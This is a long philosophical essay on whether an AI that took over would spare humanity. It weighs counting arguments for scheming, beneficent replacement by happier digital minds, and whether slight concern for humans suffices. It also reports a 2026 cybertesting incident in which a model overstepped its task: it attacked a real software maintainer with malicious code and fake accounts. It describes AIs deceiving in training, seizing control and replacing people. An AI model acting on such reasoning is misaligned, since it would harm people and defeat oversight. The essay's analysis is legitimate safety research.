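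Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favour any. ("Indifference" here doesn't refer to an agent's attitude to humans.) The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere it can give almost any answer. If you count only two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, the rule gives everything a 50 per cent chance. Alexander accepts this, and says you should give a 50 per cent probability to a statement you know nothing about.

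### Whether the parody is fair

In the discussion of the essay, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and the researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument, which gives more weight to possibilities that training is more likely to produce. Simple rules get more weight because more settings of a network lead to them, and addition is much simpler than a rule that gets 992 sums right and the rest wrong. The weighted count therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

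Weighting goals by simplicity doesn't clearly favour concern for humans, though, because many goals that leave people out are also simple. Training might not separate such goals from concern for humans either. An AI that understands it is being trained can pursue almost any long-term goal by giving the right answers during training, so those answers are weak evidence of which goal it has. The addition network couldn't do this because it had no information about its situation.

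Another participant in the discussion replied that the conclusion then depends entirely on how the possibilities are weighted, not on how many there are. You will probably lose a lottery because there are many tickets and they are all equally likely to win. But if a bent coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, you can be confident that it lands heads about 60 per cent of the time, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong.

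The same participant gave an example that involves goals. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learnt to run to the right and ignore the coin. When they placed the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learnt the intended goal, even though a huge number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels. This is encouraging evidence about how training works, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the agent was far too simple to hide a goal.

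Belrose and Pope also point out that training shapes AIs to imitate data in which people pursue human goals, and that nobody would find these systems economically useful if they didn't generalise the way people want. This is their best reason for rejecting the idea that an AI would have a randomly chosen goal. But companies select for usefulness in situations their customers actually meet, which don't include one where a model has taken over the world. In an office, an assistant that cared about people might be no more useful than one that only liked completing tasks.

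Belrose and Pope reply that an AI has no true goal hidden behind its behaviour. Saying that it has a goal just describes what it does, so an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aligned in every sense that matters. Even on that view, someone has to predict how it will behave in a situation unlike any it has met before. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at about 0.1 per cent or less, partly because they argue that neural networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. Their case against counting arguments could not support so low a figure by itself, because refuting a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming.

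### Grown rather than built

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to optimism about training in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe today's AIs as "grown rather than crafted". Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they don't choose the billions of numbers that result and can't yet read an AI's goals from them. Nobody could assemble a team that understood every part of a large language model, as is possible with ordinary software. An AI might therefore behave humanely in training for reasons that would lead it to do something else once it had far more options.

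This is a good reason not to trust an AI's behaviour too much, but it doesn't show that the AI is indifferent. If developers understand the process too poorly to be sure it produces concern for people, outsiders can't be sure that it doesn't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that they support their claim about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could prove wrong. That is a fair criticism of their confidence, but a claim that is hard to test can still be true, and the optimists can't cite any test of a superintelligence either.

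*Counting arguments in AI safety* offers an analogy from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. But evolution gave most clever animals legs, because legs are useful to them. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to create a training process that makes not killing people as common among AIs as legs are among clever animals.

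One reader of that essay still defended counting as a starting point, arguing that almost any reasonable way of choosing AIs at random would make friendly ones extremely rare. But the reader agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. To illustrate this with offhand numbers, the reader put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. The reader guessed that the chance would be about 50 per cent for a network trained on human text and then trained further by developers.

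## Whether existing people count for more than a better use of their resources

Even if training produces an AI that cares about living beings, it could still decide to get rid of the people alive today. Greenblatt raised this possibility in the discussion of his notes on AI takeover. He wrote that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor humans, who "just happened to be using the matter/energy to start with". By the same reasoning, it would kill aliens for their matter even if sparing them took almost nothing from it.

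His remark depends on a distinction between outcome values and respect for existing beings. An agent with an outcome value wants the world to contain as much as possible of some kind of thing, such as happiness, knowledge or paperclips. An agent that respects existing beings will not kill them or push them aside, even to replace them with something better. For example, a breeder who wants the fastest greyhounds will replace a slow dog with a faster one, but an owner who loves the slow dog will keep it.

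### Benevolence that replaces people

An AI that values good outcomes can threaten humans even when its values are kind. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more well-being from any resource than everyone else does that giving it everything would maximise total well-being. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2020 that digital minds might be real utility monsters, because they could need few resources to run and might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time. They call such minds super-beneficiaries, or "supers".

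Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten supers, each with 100 times the human's well-being. The same resources would then yield 1,000 times as much well-being. According to the principle of beneficent replacement, replacing a happy human with ten such supers always makes a population better. The table starts with 100 humans, each with a well-being of 1, and applies the principle until no humans are left.

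| What makes an outcome better | 100 humans | After one swap | After 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | About 10 | 100 |
| Sum of the square roots of each being's well-being | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Total, ignoring any well-being above the human level | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

The square roots represent prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off. They shrink the supers' advantage but don't remove it. Every swap is an improvement by all four measures, so anyone who ranks outcomes by any of them has to prefer the world with no humans.

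An AI that ranked outcomes like this would place a final value on humans as happy beings, so *F* is above zero and premise 1 is false. But *V*, which is now the worth of the supers it could support with the same resources, is a thousand times larger. Benevolence would therefore lead the AI to take the resources people live on.

The philosopher who formulated beneficent replacement did so in order to reject it. He or she treats it as a fixed point that sacrificing humanity to the supers would be wrong, and looks for a theory that agrees while still counting nothing except well-being. The result is group prioritarianism, which adds up the well-being within each group and then gives less weight to further gains as a group's total grows. If humans get *x* per cent of all resources and supers get *y* per cent, a version with square roots gives the outcome a value of

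√*x* + √(1000*y*).

This is highest when *y* is 1,000 times *x*, so humans get about 0.1 per cent. That would be 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. If the formula uses logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half.

The theory's implications depend heavily on how individuals are grouped. If humans and supers form one group, the humans get nothing, and if each individual is a separate group, the theory reduces to ordinary prioritarianism. The theory also protects humanity as a group rather than the people now in it, so an AI could raise the group's total by replacing you with a happier human.

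Person-affecting views come closer to protecting existing people. On a strict version, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. Creating supers then improves nothing, since nobody gains by coming into existence, whereas killing people is bad for them. But such a view gives later generations little protection. An AI that let everyone live out a full life but prevented any more births would harm few people other than those who wanted children.

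### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued more generally for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it contains. They can also value it because of a special relation to it, as you might value your grandmother's ring. Cohen added that we have to accept some things as given, because not everything can or should be shaped to our aims.

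Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten new children and twice as many animals as before. Job might reasonably think that the new animals make up for the ones he lost, but the new children do not make the deaths of the first any less bad. Nebel suggests that we have a similar reason to preserve the *Mona Lisa*, the University of Oxford or a stranger from Boise, even if something equally good or slightly better would take their place.

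A critic can reply that the example works because Job loves his children. Love makes us unwilling to swap our families for better ones, but this may be a fact about love rather than about value. If so, the example gives nobody a reason to preserve a stranger, or a statue that nobody cares about.

Philosophers who accept Cohen's conclusion disagree about what supports it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of conservatism, and argues that the object-affecting version solves problems the other two face. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues from the psychology of attachment. We become attached to valuable things in our lives, and on Quigley's account the pain of breaking an attachment is a reason to favour things someone is attached to over things nobody is attached to.

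The difference matters if an AI is deciding. Quigley's reason could move an AI that has no attachments of its own but wants to avoid causing pain. It would give that AI a strong reason to spare cathedrals and family photographs, because destroying them would hurt people who went on living. The reason to spare humanity as a whole would be weaker, because if the AI killed everyone at once and without warning, nobody would be left to feel the loss.

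The strength of the bias matters even more. In his review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, which reprints Cohen's essay, Ralf Bader describes the bias as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement could outweigh it. Someone might refuse to melt down a good statue to make a slightly better one, but still give it up for a thousand masterpieces.

The AI's other options might be better by far more than that. An AI that wanted to fill the reachable universe with happy minds would lose more than 10 billion stars by waiting a month for our sake, and the Sun alone gives off enough energy to supply about 4 × 10²⁴ human bodies with 100 watts each. If the AI only gave living people extra weight, that weight would have to be astronomical to protect them. A flat refusal to kill people would protect them much more reliably, because it wouldn't depend on how much the AI could gain.

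Cohen's principle applies to anything valuable that exists, not just humans, so it favours people only over replacements that the AI hasn't made yet. If the AI had already created a trillion supers who were short of energy, the principle would apply to them too, and it wouldn't determine whose needs came first.

### The reversal test

Perhaps the wish to keep humanity as it is comes only from habit. People often prefer an arrangement because it is the one they have. In a study of Californian electricity customers, one group had very reliable service and another had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper one. In the second, 58.3 per cent chose to keep theirs and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

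Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe these results and propose a way to detect the bias. Under their test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it by safe medical means, but hardly any of them would like to lower it.

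The same test applies to replacing people with happier beings. Somebody who objects to that would surely also object to replacing them with less happy ones. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if people today were exactly as happy as a population ought to be.

Nebel replies that a conservative can explain this without any coincidence, because both changes would destroy something valuable that already exists, which is a reason against both. The objector does not have to claim that the human level of happiness is ideal, only that killing people to raise or lower it has a serious drawback. Nebel grants that this reason might not outweigh the benefits of a change. Clarke (2016) also argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

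Bostrom and Ord have a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply will slightly damage everybody's brain, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, everyone will become cleverer than before. Nobody would want to poison the water to prevent this, so the higher level of intelligence was apparently already acceptable.

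Suppose instead that a disease stops humans from having children, and people create supers to keep civilisation going. When a cure arrives, few would want to destroy the supers to make room for human babies. By the test's logic, this reluctance implies that making supers instead of humans would have been a good idea even without the disease. But people could also be reluctant because the supers now exist and killing them would be wrong. The test therefore can't distinguish bias from respect for those who already exist when the change creates or destroys someone.

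Bostrom and Ord didn't design the reversal test for cases where existing people would lose the resources they live on. They wrote about continuous quantities, such as intelligence or lifespan, and considered only consequences, leaving open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their results. The people in their main examples also survive the change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a radical enough enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person.

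### Siding with humans

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a narrower preference for human beings because they are human. He observed that when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we mobilise as many resources as we can to rescue them. We don't first ask how intelligent or self-aware each of them is.

Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Singer thinks the seriousness of killing a creature depends on its actual mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality, and that we should consider each creature individually. Williams doubts the analogy because racists, when they had to justify themselves, made further claims, such as false ones about intelligence. People who give "it's a human being" as a reason usually have no further claim to offer and do not seem to need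 one.

Williams also asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because we prize it, then being human should count too, since we also prize human beings. If it counts because self-aware creatures make the world better whatever anyone thinks, that assumes a cosmic point of view from which some things have absolute importance, and Williams thinks no such point of view exists. He thinks it is enough that humans are important to humans.

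Read as an ethical claim, "no a priori reason" means that impartial morality does not put humans first. Williams could agree that nothing outside human life puts them first and still hold that people may defend themselves without such a ranking.

Utilitarians sometimes recommend correcting our sympathies by imagining an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and minds all of it equally. Williams thinks they have not considered what that would be like, because anyone who adequately grasped all that suffering and acted on it would annihilate the planet. Most utilitarians would answer that happiness counts too. But Williams's conclusion holds for an AI whose only aim is to minimise suffering, because there is no suffering on a planet without life.

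Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines that fair-minded, benevolent aliens arrive after studying human history. They might conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that things in this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Humans who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

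An AI that replaced people with supers would be in the position of those aliens. Williams gives people a good reason to resist it but gives the AI no reason to hold back, because loyalty to humanity comes from being a member of the species. An AI with a similar loyalty might side with other AIs. Williams also considered principles that humans and aliens might share, but thought these might at best lead them to live apart under a non-aggression pact, which an AI would not need after a takeover.

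### Aliens and a planet of paperclippers

Greenblatt starts his case for respect from human behavior. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

One reader of his notes roughly estimated how much an AI would give up by sparing people. Keeping one person comfortable might take 100 times their weight in matter, or about 8 tonnes. An advanced computer made from that much matter could do as much work in one second as all the world's present computers could in about 3 billion years. Another reader pointed out that if this is enough reason for an AI not to spare people, it might be enough for us too. On reflection, people who valued what such computers could do would also prefer a universe without biological humans.

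Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans would kill aliens, or do something as bad from the aliens' perspective, if the aliens wanted to go on living on their planet and did not want to become computronium. He finds it reasonably plausible that an AI could have the same respect for what existing intelligent beings want.

The history of how strong groups have treated weak ones is not very reassuring. Europeans who settled in the Americas sometimes justified taking land by arguing that farms would feed more people than hunting did, which is close to the argument for beneficent replacement. But that land was very valuable to the settlers, whereas Greenblatt's aliens occupy a single planet in a universe full of planets. His question is what humans would do when sparing someone means giving up very little.

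Other readers thought humans would respect the aliens less than Greenblatt supposes. One expected people to scan the aliens and run them as software, even without their consent, because the matter saved could support vastly more minds. The same reader thought humans probably wouldn't let the aliens build a superintelligence.

A harder case is a planet of conscious paperclippers. They are not single-minded, and their children would learn to enjoy other things if somebody else raised them. But most paperclippers believe that the best possible future is one where they build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser and let it turn everyone into paperclips, including children. They would strongly object to any interference and would not accept a large supply of paperclips elsewhere as compensation, just as humans would not agree to die in exchange for a utopia in another galaxy. The reader who invented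 this planet predicts that many humans would demand armed intervention.

If so, humans do not simply respect what existing beings want, since saving the children from death means overruling nearly every adult on the planet. But people who intervened would be acting for the sake of individuals who already exist, not to take the planet's matter. The case is therefore better evidence that humans would take away the paperclippers' control over their future than that humans would kill them.

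An AI might treat us the same way. In a milder version of Williams's story, the aliens let people live but painlessly rid them of the customs and loyalties they have found to cause conflict. An AI that cared about each of us but thought poorly of our judgement could likewise disempower us.

### Whether something better would replace us

Some people in the AI industry are fairly relaxed about machines replacing us. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for good results), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, given that humans themselves succeeded earlier species. According to the New York Times, Google's co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life.

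Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, also in the online supplement to their book, that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they would hate to see people create thinking, feeling machines and then enslave them. But they consider it villainous to kill everyone who stands in the way of a better future, and they call the destruction of humanity a tragedy in its own right.

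Mainly, they don't expect anything better to replace us. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and a conscious one might not want to fill the universe with other conscious minds. They argue that most possible minds don't value the flourishing of minds unlike themselves. Such an AI would leave no room for other civilisations, including those of any aliens it met.

In a parable by Soares, an engineer says that the AI he is building won't be obsessed with one thing. A colleague answers that humans would look obsessed to anyone who wants titanium cubes, because we would turn galaxies into happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. The AI then escapes, burns every living thing for fuel and fills the universe with intricate puppet shows, with nobody to watch them. Its values are as complicated as the engineers had hoped, but it cares no more about happy civilisations than we do about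 titanium cubes.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody has to choose between humanity and a universe of blissful superhuman beings, because a hastily built AI would neither spare humanity nor create those beings. Their argument rests on a disputed prediction about what such an AI would want. Someone who expected it to create happy minds would still have to choose.

### Reasons that need someone to care

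In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against several complaints from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Another is that he relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that a consideration is a reason for you only if it connects with something you already care about.

Premise 1 stands whether or not that view is correct. If it is correct, an indifferent AI has no reason to spare people for their own sake, however good Cohen's arguments are. If it is wrong, the AI may have such a reason and still not care about it.

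The arguments could influence an AI that already had some respect for existing beings alongside its values about outcomes. Such an AI might notice that this respect was preventing a great deal of happiness and dismiss it as a bias left over from human training data. Cohen and Nebel would give it grounds for keeping that respect. But their arguments are about what is worth preserving, and they are not evidence that training will produce an AI that agrees with them, or one whose respect is strong enough to keep people alive.

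## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough

Under Premise 1, the AI's final values do not include humans, so *F* is exactly zero. But concern comes in degrees. A cyclist who would never give money to a pigeon charity may still steer around a pigeon in the road. Similarly, an AI with a slight concern for humans, one that is real but very small compared with its other values, might take over and still leave people alive if this took little enough from its other projects.

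### Christiano's argument

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. He argues that with so little to gain, almost any preference about humans, for or against them, would decide whether the AI spared them. He therefore thinks the whole dispute depends on whether an AI would have such a preference.

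A trillionth of what humanity earns in a year is about $100. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Humans would be more salient to an AI than any of these are to us, since we made it and it has dealt with us from the beginning. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that an AI would care a little about humans, but not a chance as low as 10 per cent.

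In another exchange with Soares, he measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is well over a millionth, and he understands Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI's would be below a trillionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be so confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

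He also argues that minds are messy. Suppose an AI has *n* separate preferences, and each has a probability *p* of favouring people. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an AI had 1,000 preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring people, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent. If all the preferences had equal weight, one that favoured people would have a thousandth of the total, a million times the billionth that might be needed. But this calculation assumes that the preferences are independent. If they all grew out of the same few training tasks, the chance that any of the thousand favoured people might be little higher than the chance for a single preference.

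The formula also applies to unpleasant preferences. A participant in the discussion asked why an AI with a small wish to respect weaker beings would not have an equally small wish to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano agrees that an AI might want things for humans that conflict with their survival, and his estimates allow for this. He expects spite to be rarer than kindness because an AI gains little from spite during training, whereas developers reward it for doing things people like. That seems right for a chatbot but less obvious for an AI that learns by competing against other AIs.

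Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived among allies, and predicted other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI shares none of this history. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, kindness can't be that unlikely, because other minds will have accidents of their own. The total of ten independent influences also varies less, relative to its size, than any one of them. He adds that AIs learn by imitating people who are known to be kind.

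One opposing argument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not smart enough to work out exactly when being kind helped them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano answers that training would remove kindness only if kindness was a handicap in training. He concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if it spent long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. Outsiders could find out, at least in principle, whether developers set such tasks, which makes this disagreement more useful than the one about our ancestors.

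### Slight in amount or slight as a share

A reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of your money on it. Someone who gets $5 worth of pleasure from a peach and 5 cents' worth from an apple spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1 per cent of it into apples.

An AI might value each galaxy at 1 and the survival of humanity at 0.01. Keeping the Earth livable for people might delay it by a month, which would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. It would therefore let humanity die, even though it prefers a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them. A second AI might instead set aside a millionth of its resources for humanity. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, that is 20,000 galaxies, far more than the quarter of a galaxy it would lose by sparing people.

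| The AI's concern for humanity | The most it would give up | The longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.01 of a galaxy | 0.01 of a galaxy | About a day |
| A trillionth of its budget | 0.02 of a galaxy | About 2 days |
| A billionth of its budget | 20 galaxies | 5 to 7 years |
| A millionth of its budget | 20,000 galaxies | 5,000 to 7,000 years |

Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and *N* the number of galaxies it could reach. An AI that values humanity at a fixed *h* galaxies spares it when

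*h* > *c* × *N*,

so the larger the universe, the worse people's prospects. An AI that reserves a share *w* of its budget spares humanity when *w* > *c*, and the size of the universe drops out.

A fixed amount of concern for humans is easy to misjudge. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would wait less than half an hour to avoid killing 8 billion people, because their lives are worth only 8 million stars to it and a month's delay loses it more than 10 billion. The commenter had concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, reasoning that 8 billion deaths would outweigh the solar system but not the reachable universe.

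The two kinds of concern lead to different outcomes because the first AI values its twenty-billionth galaxy as much as its first. Suppose instead that it valued the logarithm of the number of galaxies, so that each doubling was worth the same. Losing a quarter of one of its 20 billion galaxies would then lower its score by about 10⁻¹¹, and a concern of 0.01 would be hundreds of millions of times larger than necessary. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the AI's other wants become less pressing as it satisfies them, or if it divides its budget among its wants as a parliament divides money among parties.

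Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he had meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they are. He finds this a natural way for a mind to care. The reader thought it natural for humans and parliaments but a poor fit for an AI trained by reward. Neither had data, and ordinary training could provide little or none, because an assistant with a fixed amount of computing time behaves the same under either kind of concern. The difference appears only when that amount grows by many orders of magnitude.

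The same reader raised a problem about long plans. Suppose "slight concern" means that a model picks the humane option 90 per cent of the time. If preserving the Earth takes 100 such choices in a row, the Earth has about a 0.003 per cent chance of surviving. An AI could avoid this by deciding once and building a separate system to carry out the decision, but it would have to care enough at that moment to want to bind itself.

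### Whether the concern would be for living people

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a slight concern for humans would still be recognisable by the time an AI could act on it. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they compare this concern to the human wish to preserve nature. People with this wish might still, if they could, rid the world of mosquitoes that kill children, or anaesthetise animals that parasites are eating alive. Their other values would change what they preserved. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too, and Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that we would like the results.

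A slight concern for humans could also take many forms. Suppose an AI picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devoted a billionth of the universe to it. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone forever to the moral standards of the 2020s, when its training began. Or it might count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, since they don't expect an AI to develop even this much concern for humans.

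Soares gave a more everyday example in his exchange with Christiano. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI could likewise spend its small budget for humans on something similar to humans that appeals to it more. *F* protects living people only if they are the best available means of satisfying the AI's concern. For example, an AI that had learnt to like expressions of gratitude from users could get more of them from simple programs than from 8 billion people.

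Christiano thinks this misdescribes how caring works. When people try to help a creature and see that it hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. They would ask those they were trying to help, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them. He calls it "really misleading" to suggest that only a very rare and precise form of caring could avoid that mistake. Soares answered that the danger was subtler, because people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up with a result they would never have chosen. Even so, the exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them.

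Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expects an AI's slight concern for humans to disappear as the AI learns more. People once cared about what the gods wanted, and most of them stopped when gods no longer fitted what they knew. An AI might come to see "what this human wants" as a similarly confused idea. Christiano took this to be a prediction about what long reflection does to any mind, including a human one, and doubted that people would give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to think.

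It can be hard to say who is right about minds nobody has built, but the objection is stronger against some kinds of concern than others.

 

A slight concern for humans threatens people most if the AI values things that resemble them, such as human voices or human approval. The risk is lowest if the AI leaves people a small allotment and does not interfere, since that requires little interpretation of what they want. People would still need the AI to let sunlight through and keep its waste heat away from the Earth.

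### Aims too small to act on

An AI could have the right sort of concern and never act on it. Greenblatt gives this about a 20 per cent chance, partly because impatience or an industrial race between AIs can make a month's delay a serious loss. His other reason is that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. For example, a company might sincerely want a hedgehog crossing in its car park and still not build one for fifty years.

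He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better able to look after such things. Another participant in the debate thought it would be less able to, because working out how much sunlight to spare would take more computing than the sunlight was worth. That might be right for an AI whose concern is a small fixed amount, but it can't be right for one that reserves a billionth of its resources. That share would be 20 galaxies, so the AI could use one for the calculation and have 19 left.

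Competition could also weaken a slight concern for humans over many generations of AIs, because those that spent nothing on humans would outgrow the rest. Christiano replies that this pressure would be tiny. If one family of AIs diverts a millionth of its output to humans at every doubling and a rival family diverts nothing, the first is only about 0.1 per cent smaller after 1,000 doublings. But sparing people takes the largest share of the AIs' resources at the start, when the Earth is most of what they have and rivals are most likely to be fighting over it. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to cooperate before their factories boiled the oceans.

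### How trained models treat bystanders

Some of the most direct evidence about existing models comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The institute's own *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

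The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode without a real internet connection to find out whether the model would have stopped had it known they were real. They took the model's summary of its own work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four pieces added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

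Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would do real harm. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also reasoned more often that it might be being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

These results suggest that knowing about a victim may not be enough to restrain a model. They are weaker evidence against Christiano, because holding back could have meant failing the task, whereas his argument concerns an AI that need only give up a billionth of what it wants. A model could be willing to give up far more than that for strangers and still attack. The replay fits the worry about neglect better. In many of the runs in which a model attacked, the model never considered harm to real people in its written reasoning. The share of attacking runs in which it did ranged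 from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model.

Developers can sometimes train a model to behave better in situations that its training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes committed blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

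They then tried training on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This brought the rate close to zero, matching a set of direct examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Practice at reasoning about why some acts are wrong seems to be what carried over.

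Less encouragingly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on what they had read earlier about the character their developers intended. Good behaviour in training is therefore compatible with more than one set of values.

These experiments provide little evidence about a system able to take over the world, because it would have options that no training example included, might recognise every test, and might revise its own values. But they do make it hard to believe that models trained on human writing will reliably look after strangers, or that ethical training never generalises beyond the cases it covers.

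### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities are. His figures all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, and he presents them as guesses on a very speculative topic. He uses "extinction" to mean that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

He begins with industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive through it, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for sparing people. With a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail, the chance that one exists and is enough is

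0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent. He then makes some allowances. There may be a 30 per cent chance that AIs would care a good deal, giving humans more than a thousandth of the weight in their decisions, and that would overcome most of the obstacles. The AIs might also not want rapid growth at all. He ends with a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

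A slight concern for humans would do little to prevent the other two causes of death. An AI that was unsure of winning might kill people to improve its odds, and being willing to spend a billionth of its resources on them would not dissuade it. An AI might also actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's wider estimate |
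|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| Hostile motives | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent. Treating them as independent gives 22 per cent, because the same people can't die twice. Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

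0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

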